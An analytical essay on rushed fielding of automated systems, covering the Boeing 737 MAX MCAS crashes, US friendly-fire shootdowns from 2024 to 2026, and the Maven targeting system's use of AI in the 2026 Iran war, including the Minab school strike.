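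Pilots knew nothing about this. In 2013 Boeing employees had planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. Hours after the managers approved the stronger version in 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made stronger. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

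Kahn and colleagues, who compare Boeing's and Airbus's approaches to automation, recommend that manufacturers explain any departure from their usual design to people who already know the older model. Boeing's sales promise gave it a reason not to do so. Pilots cannot put too much trust in a system they do not know exists, so automation bias cannot explain the result.

### From the first warning to the second crash

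On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished vane to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the plane's next flight the vane gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised that the stabiliser was moving by itself. He told the crew to cut electric power to the stabiliser with two switches, and they flew on safely to Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but not the stabiliser's movement or the use of the switches.

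The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft, operating Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard.

The flight from Denpasar gave the kind of warning that people who favour learning about faults in the field hope for, but the information did not reach the next crew. The fault had appeared in service, and the crew had survived it with a remedy that took seconds. The captain should have written down what he did, though he would probably have found the problem easier to describe if his manual had mentioned MCAS.

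In early November Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond to unwanted stabiliser movement, but neither named MCAS. The FAA had deleted a reference to it from a draft. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked about it. The FAA also learned that an alert for when the two vanes gave different readings did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing had known this since August 2017 and had planned to fix it in 2020.

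In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. If the fleet flew for 30 years, that would average one crash every two years, or about a one-in-eight chance of a crash in any three months. The immediate risk on this estimate was lower, because Boeing had delivered only a small part of the eventual fleet. But the MAX had been in service for only about 19 months and had already crashed once, a day after a crew narrowly regained control. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

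Three months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and its left vane began to give false readings. MCAS activated four times. By then pilots could read about the cutout switches, and this crew used them. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

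### How much the pilots contributed

Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in their final report on Lion Air 610. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises their view that Boeing set the disaster in motion but that the other factors were also necessary. The nine included Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, reliance on one vane, a lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training, a vane that a Florida repair shop had set wrongly, missing log entries, and the crew's trouble handling many alerts at once. One investigator said the crash might not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance as issues*.

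Ethiopian investigators blamed the second crash on the aircraft in their final report, published in December 2022. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS had played a central part but objected that the report included too little about the crew. The pilots had left the engines at take-off power, which helped make the stabiliser so hard to move. The Americans thought a crew that followed the existing procedures could have recovered.

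The House committee largely defended both crews, noting that both captains and the Lion Air first officer had thousands of hours on 737s, although the Ethiopian first officer had only 207. The international technical review, by experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, focused on how the FAA had approved the aircraft. In October 2019 it found that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete function, which made it hard for any single FAA official to see the danger.

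In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. This explanation fits the Lion Air crash better than the Ethiopian Airlines crash, whose crew could have read about MCAS months earlier. It also omits MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack vane, without which pilots' familiarity with the system would have mattered much less.

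The crews probably could have saved both aircraft, since the Denpasar crew saved theirs. But that crew had a third pilot who could watch without having to fly. Boeing's test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. Boeing had expected ordinary pilots to respond quickly to a failure it had not described to them. The automation failed first in both crashes, and the pilots' mistakes mattered because the design left them so little room for error.

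### What the race cost Boeing

By January 2020, with the aircraft still grounded, Boeing put its losses from the crashes at nearly $19 billion. The most it would have owed Southwest for simulator training was about 2 per cent of that. Boeing would also have lost some orders if training had been required. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimated Boeing's profit at $12 million to $15 million per aircraft, so Boeing would have had to lose between 1,300 and 1,600 sales to lose as much money as it did from the crashes. That is more than a third of the 3,600 or so orders it had when the FAA certified the MAX. A few hours in a simulator seems very unlikely to have driven away so many customers.

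The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months, but Chinese airlines did not resume flying the MAX until January 2023. Boeing had expected a quick software fix, but engineers and regulators kept finding other problems. Southwest, one of Boeing's customers, was reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded aircraft, or about $2.3 million a day.

Boeing delivered 806 airliners in 2018 and 380 in 2019, while Airbus's deliveries rose from 800 to 863. The grounding of the MAX caused most of Boeing's drop in 2019, but the pandemic and later production problems make it hard to say how much of Airbus's lead in the following years came from the crashes. Boeing had rushed out the MAX to avoid losing ground to Airbus, and doing so probably hurt it far more than a delay would have.

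The legal penalties have been much smaller than the commercial losses. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS, but agreed the same day to defer prosecution. According to The Texas Tribune (2023), Boeing had to pay nearly $250 million in fines and set up a $500 million fund for victims' relatives. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud, but a year later it agreed not to prosecute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the department's lawyers had argued that a trial might end in an acquittal.

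Under the new deal, Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion. The Fifth Circuit calls the whole sum fines, but Fortune (2025) reports that it also covers compensation for families and Boeing's own spending on safety and quality. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 because he thought he had no authority to refuse, although he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". The appeals court turned down the families' challenge in March 2026. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court declined in May to rehear it.

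Boeing therefore has no criminal conviction over the crashes, but civil cases continue. In *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, Finn (2026) reports that a victim's widow heard Boeing admit full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court in August. The same month, a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer killed in the crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

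### What exactly was rushed

Boeing could have found the danger before anyone died, and some of its staff had found parts of it. More time might not have helped, since the engineers who recorded the ten-second result had years to act on it. In 2016, Boeing could have made the system use both vanes and prevented it from activating repeatedly, changes it later agreed to make.

Time pressure probably mattered most in that year. Flight tests had revealed a handling problem late in the programme, and Boeing strengthened MCAS without revisiting its safety analysis. Wanting to avoid training costs did at least as much harm, because it gave Boeing a reason to play down the system to the FAA and leave it out of the manual. Both pressures came from competition with Airbus. Boeing might still have hidden MCAS if it had had a longer schedule but made the same promise to its customers, so "haste" doesn't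 quite describe the cause. Even so, competition shaped these decisions far more directly than it shaped Patriot or Aegis.

### Where the comparison with war breaks down

Delaying the 737 MAX would have cost Boeing sales but killed no one, because airlines would have flown older 737s or waited for Airbus. Airbus gained from Boeing's delays, but unlike a wartime enemy, it was not trying to destroy Boeing's aircraft. An army that goes without a missile defence for a year may lose soldiers to missiles, so a delay that was clearly right for Boeing could be wrong in a war.

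Civil aviation also had outsiders who could stop the aircraft from flying. Foreign regulators grounded it while the FAA was still hesitating, and passengers could refuse to board it. The nearest military parallel is the Air Force's decision in 2003 to withdraw Patriot's authority to fire, but that came from commanders on the same side, who needed the system's protection themselves. A pilot returning to base cannot choose to avoid every friendly battery. So although armed forces may have better reasons than Boeing to field a system early, fewer people can make them stop using it.

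In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a supervisor at Boeing's factory near Seattle and a retired naval officer, told the manager in charge of the 737 that the military would halt production over safety problems like those he was seeing. By Pierson's account, the manager answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Pierson was worried about workmanship rather than MCAS, so his warning alone would not have prevented the crashes. But the manager apparently thought that a military could stop for safety problems and a company could not, whereas Hegseth argues that the military cannot wait.

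## Friendly fire from 2024 to 2026: the Red Sea, Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Between December 2024 and December 2026, American and allied forces mistakenly brought down five American fighter jets in the Middle East. A Navy cruiser shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea, Kuwaiti forces shot down three F-15Es in one morning, and an F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz after another American aircraft targeted it. All nine aviators survived. The Red Sea case is the most relevant to the argument about unreliable systems, because faults in the cruiser's equipment made it harder for the crew to identify the jet. In Kuwait, the evidence suggests that a pilot fired on the F-15Es. Very little is public yet about the F-16.

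### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, ran the air defences for the warships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The group had entered the Red Sea a week earlier and just launched its first attack on the Houthis, who answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. At about two in the morning, jets were still returning to the carrier when the Gettysburg fired a missile at one of them. The jet's two airmen saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit.

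About a minute later the ship fired at a second F/A-18. Its pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile ran out of fuel and passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The ship also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later, with many passages blacked out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describe it in detail. In early 2025, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, described further faults in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He relied on unnamed sources, so his details are less certain. Together, these accounts list at least eight ways the crew could have learned that the jets were friendly.

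| Source of identification | What went wrong | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | It failed intermittently, and the operators on duty did not know. | TWZ |
| Link 16, a data link that carries each aircraft's position and identity | It was down for about three hours that evening. | Air Force Times |
| The ship's main radar | The crew had reduced its coverage while a helicopter landed. | TWZ |
| A radar plane overhead | Its radar had problems. | TWZ |
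| The flight plan | The ship's crew believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. | Air Force Times |
| A network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft | It was down, and the ship had not reported this. | Station HYPO |
| The jet's own radar signals | An operator recognised them, but his report got stuck in the computer. | Station HYPO |
| Voice radio | Someone on the carrier said the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough. | Station HYPO |

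In 2003 Patriot's computer had labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. On the Gettysburg the jets appeared only as "unknown", and it was the crew who decided they were missiles. By Eyer's account, at least one operator had earlier received a correct encrypted IFF reply from the first jet. The ship then lost track of the jet when it shut down part of its radar for the helicopter. When the radar picked the jet up again, someone identified it as an incoming missile.

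An "unknown" label was dangerous that night because, as Eyer explains, ships in a group under attack must shoot at anything "not positively identified as friendly". He adds that the ship automatically sends an IFF query before any missile launch and will not fire if the right reply comes back. This safeguard depends on the replies getting through, but according to Eyer, a software fault sometimes left them stuck in the ship's computer, so the safeguard could fail without anyone noticing.

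The crew's ignorance of the fault mattered a great deal. Suppose equal numbers of friendly jets and enemy missiles approach a ship. If 99 of every 100 friendly jets answer the IFF query correctly, an object that stays silent has about a 1 per cent chance of being friendly. If a fault means that only half of the friendly replies get through, the chance is one in three. A crew would want other evidence before firing at those odds, but if they did not know of the fault, they would think they already had enough.

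Investigators said the Gettysburg's crew had an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators had not heard about the IFF fault.

The investigators still put much of the blame on people. They judged the captain's decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available", but accepted that some of the constraints on him were beyond his control. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but did not speak up forcefully. The investigators also thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

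Preventing the second launch would have required an order to cease fire within about a minute of the first. The group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the crew had reported a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer watching the battle for the admiral gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

Both the machine and its users failed, and it is hard to say which failure mattered more. Working IFF would very probably have saved the jet. But a Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not just on cruisers. Of the more than 30 American warships that had taken part in the fighting, only the Gettysburg is known to have shot down a friendly aircraft. The other crews must have had better information, handled the fault better or been lucky.

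### What the Navy knew, and what it rushed

Parts of the Navy knew about the faults well before the shooting. According to Business Insider, investigators found that early in the deployment the Navy had noticed "significant degradation" in the system that lets the Gettysburg share information with other units. Several sailors had seen the IFF fail in different ways. The ship did not properly report these failures to its superiors, and the strike group did little about the ones it knew of. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and training.

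This limits the Red Sea campaign as evidence for quick feedback. By January 2025 the Navy could analyse an engagement within 48 hours, but a quick analysis of shots at Houthi missiles would not necessarily reveal that friendly aircraft were disappearing from the screen. The sailors could see this, but their knowledge did not reach the people who could have acted on it. After the shooting, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis, and officers praised the contractors' speed. The repairs might have been made before the shooting if someone had pressed for them in the autumn.

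Haste affected the crew's preparation. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the rest of the group. The ships had trained together beforehand, but an official in the group told investigators that he would have liked more than two days at sea for that training. He said they had moved through a list of tasks with no time to try something else when one did not work. Eyer claims that the Gettysburg's performance would once have counted as failing, and that the Navy certified the ship anyway because it had too few cruisers.

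It is less clear whether anyone rushed the software. Eyer says that the program connected to the ship's IFF was "rushed to the point of being forced" and arrived with serious faults that nobody disclosed to the crew. If he is right, this is the clearest military example so far of hurried software contributing to friendly fire. The investigation later listed faults in IFF and in the identification messages sent over Link 16, which supports part of his account. Navy officers also acknowledged errors in the Aegis code. But there is no published finding that the Navy delivered the program too early.

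Eyer probably overstates the software's share of the blame, because he calls the shooting "inevitable" but also names several people who could have stopped it. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, a lack of cohesion and sailors who did not speak up as causes, but does not mention the equipment. Someone who read only the summary would think the crew had misused a working system.

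If the program was rushed, an update introduced a new fault into the Gettysburg's old Aegis system. Decades of experience with Aegis would then have done little to protect the crew, because they had learned to rely on a version that behaved differently. At the very least, someone could have sent them a list of the new program's known faults.

The Navy lost a jet worth about $60 million, and both airmen returned safely. There is no public sign that anyone restricted the ships' authority to fire, the way the Air Force restricted Patriot's in 2003. Pilots lost some confidence. Accounts from the aircrew appeared on social media, and investigators found that the airmen were upset because they saw nobody acting to prevent a repeat.

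The two mistakes amount to about 0.5 per cent of the Navy's 400 or so engagements of Houthi weapons, compared with 18 per cent for Patriot in 2003. But the Houthis gave the Navy far more real targets than Iraq gave Patriot, which lowers the Navy's share however error-prone its ships were. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly flights near the ships, which the Navy has not published.

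A German warship also made this kind of mistake in February 2024, when it fired at an American Reaper drone in the Red Sea, according to Business Insider. The missiles did not reach the drone because of a fault in the ship's radar.

### Kuwait, 2 March 2026

On the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait at 7:03 a.m. local time. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

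That wording suggested that a ground battery was responsible. Kuwait has Patriots, and rumours soon spread that one of them was to blame. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* compared the loss to the Patriot shootings of 2003. If a Patriot had fired, the comparison would have been natural, and disturbing after 23 years of repairs.

A Kuwaiti fighter almost certainly shot down the three US F-15Es. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 launched three missiles, based on three people familiar with early accounts. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that Air & Space Forces Magazine heard a similar account from its own sources. A video that appeared later seems to show an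 F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. In TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), Thomas Newdick argues that the damage fits small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. He could not confirm that the video was authentic, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

By June, Naylor (2026) was describing the Kuwaiti F/A-18's role as fact in *F-15E pilot downed over Iran had been shot down a month prior*, an article sourced to current and former Air Force officials. CENTCOM's phrase was not necessarily false, since fighters are part of a country's air defences, but it encouraged people to blame the wrong kind of weapon.

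A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that the jet's radar tracks a target and points such a missile's heat-seeking sensor at it. If the missile can reach the target, the pilot sees the word SHOOT and pulls the trigger. The automation helps the pilot aim and shows when the target is in range, but the pilot still has to know whose aircraft it is.

How the Kuwaiti pilot identified the F-15Es is unknown. In remarks reprinted by The Sunday Guardian, a former Air Force pilot called the shootings "perplexing" because the first step in air defence is to send an IFF query. The former F/A-18 pilot suggested that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti to the wrong aircraft, and that the Kuwaiti then saw what he expected to see. That would resemble the Vincennes case, in which the crew kept believing they were tracking an F-14 after one false report. But the former F/A-18 pilot found even this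 hard to believe for three aircraft in succession at close range. He thought an accidental launch could explain only one of the losses. Another pilot wondered whether the Kuwaiti had attacked deliberately, which Newdick also found hard to believe.

CENTCOM promised more information when its investigation allowed but had published no findings by early December. So there is no evidence that automation failed, and no way to tell whether anyone knew of the danger beforehand or whether haste played a part. A broken IFF set or a faulty data link may still have misled the pilot.

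The United States lost three fighters in one morning, more friendly aircraft than Patriot shot down in 2003. All six airmen survived. One of the pilots was flying combat missions again within five weeks, and an Iranian missile shot him down on 3 April. The alliance with Kuwait does not seem to have suffered, since CENTCOM publicly thanked Kuwait's forces on the day the three fighters were lost.

### The Strait of Hormuz, 4 December 2026

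The F-16 went down off Oman after Iran's Revolutionary Guard had launched drones and missiles towards merchant ships and American forces. The pilot ejected and was soon safe. Iranian officials said another American aircraft had hit the jet, and two days later CENTCOM partly agreed. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes CENTCOM's preliminary finding that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

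An unnamed American official confirmed that American forces had fired on the F-16, according to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026). Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet before it went down. The pilot may have ejected before any impact, as the F/A-18's crew did in 2024.

The full investigation continues. CENTCOM has not said what type of aircraft fired, what weapon it used, how its crew (if it had one) identified the target or whether IFF was working. Until it does, the case adds only the loss of one fighter to the record, and neither side of the argument about automation can use it as evidence.

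Even the preliminary finding may change. The military's first account of the Gettysburg shooting mentioned one jet "flying off" the carrier, but The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* later reported that two jets had been lining up to land.

On the day CENTCOM announced its finding, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting" for attacks on American or allied forces by their own side. Cunningham (2026), in *CENTCOM confirms F-16 pilot's forced ejection near Strait of Hormuz*, quotes the justification that there is nothing friendly about such fire and that troops deserve "the most accurate terminology".

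The old term is odd, but "incorrect targeting" is vaguer. In ordinary English, it also covers a strike on a civilian house or an empty field. It leaves out the distinctive feature of these cases, that the victims were on the same side.

### When people identify the target

Friendly fire was common long before computers chose targets. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* found that it caused 24 per cent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. The Patriot missile system's automatic mode caused none of those deaths.

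In one incident that GAO investigated, an Apache helicopter battalion commander read the wrong grid coordinate from his navigation system. The error placed two American armoured vehicles exactly where ground troops had reported the enemy, and the ground commander relied on the battalion commander's report.

A worse mistake followed in 1994, when two American F-15 pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (2026) explains that the crew of a radar plane knew the Black Hawks were in the area but did not tell the pilots. The pilots failed to identify the helicopters electronically, then flew past each one once, and the leader mistook them for enemy aircraft. Although both pilots had looked at the helicopters, they killed more than eight times as many people as Patriot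 did in 2003.

These cases weaken any argument based only on how many friendly aircraft an automated system shoots down. That figure should be compared with the number that human operators would have shot down in the same sky with the same information, which nobody knows. Patriot's record in 2003 still looks bad, because its computer reported missiles that did not exist, and a person with a view of the air traffic would probably have doubted them. On the Gettysburg, the crew did badly when IFF and Link 16 failed, and both are automated systems built to prevent this kind of mistake. The case supports critics who want more reliable equipment much better than it supports anyone who thinks human judgement is enough.

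A software fault can affect far more equipment than a human mistake usually does. The F-15 pilots' error in 1994 was limited to two aircraft, while the IFF fault that the Navy found after the Gettysburg shooting was present across its surface fleet. Any of those ships could have lost track of a friendly jet in the same way, and more training for one crew would not have removed the fault from the other ships.

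## Military AI fielded at speed in 2025 and 2026

The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI program for choosing and planning strikes, has a much wider reach than the Gettysburg's faulty IFF software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that Maven grew from 20,000 users in May 2025 to roughly 80,000 about a year later. American forces relied on Maven, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

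The Pentagon started Maven in 2017, years before Hegseth's January strategy. Palantir, its main contractor, announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. When the military used Maven in the war, the system had years of use behind it, and Claude was a fairly new, general-purpose part. The war was therefore an easier test for Maven than it would be for a model released a month earlier.

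### From a satellite image to a strike

The Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, show roughly this sequence:

1. Maven collects data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has since added more.
2. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise particular kinds of object, draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target.
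3. A person checks the label and selects the target.
4. The software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it by time, distance and fuel.
5. A person picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

The language model lets analysts ask questions in ordinary English and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

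This is equivalent to Patriot's semi-automatic mode. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, has said that people will always make the final decision. Military doctrine also requires these people to positively identify the target, estimate the harm to civilians and get a legal review. But witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

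Like Patriot crews, people who use Maven may have no independent way to check the computer. Maven is convenient because it replaces eight or nine separate systems with one screen, but this means a reviewer may be checking a recommendation against the same data that produced it. In that case, an error in the data would mislead the reviewer too.

Time is the other constraint. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Intelligence officials have since set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If a team of 20 met that goal, with one person handling each decision, they would have 72 seconds for each:

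20 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000 = 72

Israeli reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person that a system called Lavender flagged in Gaza, though Israel's military disputes parts of that account. Seventy-two seconds is better but still very little time for three kinds of review.

### What the thousand and the 13,000 count

CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 13,000 targets struck by 6 April, the 38th day of the war. One target can take several strikes, so this is not a count of strikes, though people often describe it that way. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that the operation had used Maven for strike missions against all 13,000 targets, though he did not mean that the software had found them all.

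General Dan Caine said more than 4,000 of the targets emerged during the fighting, according to LatestLY. The other 9,000 or so were presumably on lists drawn up beforehand. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that CENTCOM has compiled such a list over decades, and that AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. By that account, people first identified most of the targets the United States hit, and Maven helped to rank the targets and match weapons to them.

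The reported number of targets the system suggested for the first day has grown over time. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in those 24 hours. According to The Decoder's summary, The Washington Post originally reported that the system had suggested "hundreds" of targets. Later accounts, including Kane and Chaudhry's, say that Claude and Maven generated and prioritised roughly 1,000, which seems to merge the two numbers.

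Estimates of how much Maven speeds up targeting are also hard to reconcile. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion. If their comparison is roughly right, the military could already hit several hundred targets a day without Maven, and CSIS's estimate is too high. The reduction in staff is clearer, since the 2003 team needed a hundred times as many people.

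An official at the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon gave still larger numbers, which Steckler quotes. Computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The actual campaign was much slower:

13,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 342 a day

Al-Monitor (2026) cites a similar estimate of 300 to 500 a day after the first three weeks. If the 5,000 figure is accurate, the military struck about one-fifteenth of what it could process, and aircraft, munitions or a shortage of worthwhile targets must have limited the pace of strikes. Reviewers could probably have spent several times as long on each fixed target without slowing the bombing. Moving targets are different because a missile launcher may drive away while someone checks.

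### How accurate is it?

The latest public accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024. In evaluations by the same Army corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times.

These figures are too old to describe the system that American forces used in Iran. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since 2024, but it is discussing the productivity of targeting teams and gives no newer accuracy figure. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed in the war. The figures also cover only computer vision. For language models, Kane and Chaudhry cite a test in which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. That test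 is a poor guide to Maven because, according to Albergotti, Claude mostly scans and summarises documents there.

People check Maven's labels, so an error rate of 40 per cent would not mean that 40 per cent of strikes hit the wrong thing. At its 2024 accuracy, Maven would mislabel 400 of every 1,000 objects, while analysts working alone would mislabel 160. To do as well with Maven as without it, the analysts must catch 240 of its 400 mistakes, or 60 per cent, without rejecting any correct labels. Careful analysts could well catch more, and would then be both faster and more accurate with Maven. Hurried analysts who caught only half would let 200 mistakes through, 40 more than they would make working alone.

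Defenders of Maven can fairly object that, without it, drone footage often got no careful review. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. A model that flags 60 per cent of what matters in such footage is a large improvement if someone checks what it flags.

Even a correct label can lead to a bad strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack during the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor says they were farm labourers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim. The detection was correct, but it did not show who was in the vehicle. Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where the military introduced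 it in December 2017. The number of strikes it assisted there is still secret, so the analysis cannot show that it increased harm either.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The most cited count is 156 people killed, 120 of them children, though Klare puts the toll above 170. American officials have told several news organisations that the United States was responsible.

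The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. It had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target when the agency passed the data to CENTCOM. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The people preparing the strike missed the analyst's note because their computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.

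This evidence points to outdated intelligence rather than an AI error. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. The Washington Post's reporting, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also traced it to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have prevented the mistake, because comparing old and new satellite images, or just searching the internet, would have revealed the school. Reviewers could have asked for a computer comparison of the images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

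Some accounts still describe AI as a contributing factor. Klare writes that someone added the site to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) lists over-reliance on AI among the reported causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. These accounts fit the other evidence, because a system that ranks targets and assigns weapons in minutes will pass on a wrong label just as quickly. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up this type of error if it copies what the military already does. But no published finding establishes that this happened at Minab.

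The label had been wrong for about ten years, so the rush to adopt AI did not create the error, though haste may have made it harder to catch. Reviewers normally take a second look at planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but the school was one of about 1,000 targets that day. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had also removed a safeguard in 2025, when it ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. That decision reflected Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality" more than any hurry to field software.

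The strike did political damage but did not weaken American forces. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how the military was using AI in Iran. Support for the war has fallen sharply in the United States, but nobody can say how much of that decline is due to the strike on the school.

Hegseth's case for fielding imperfect systems depends on learning quickly from what goes wrong. Crews in the Red Sea got an analysis of each engagement within 48 hours. After the Iran school strike, however, military leaders had still not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind it by mid-July, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). That month, members of Congress were demanding the findings of the Pentagon's probe into the strike (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe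 of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon still had not released them in late November.

### Fewer testers, more models

In May 2025 Hegseth gave the Pentagon's operational testing office seven days to cut its staff roughly in half. Kane and Chaudhry report that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The office that handles responsible AI began writing clearer testing procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to buyouts and an order to return to in-person work. On 1 May, after the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon raised the number of companies that could supply AI models to its most secret networks from one to eight.

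The presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but assigned no office or money to it. The memorandum did order standard testing methods and a reserve corps of outside experts, which Kane and Chaudhry welcome. Congress had already authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight subcommittee. As of August, the deadlines had passed and none of them existed.

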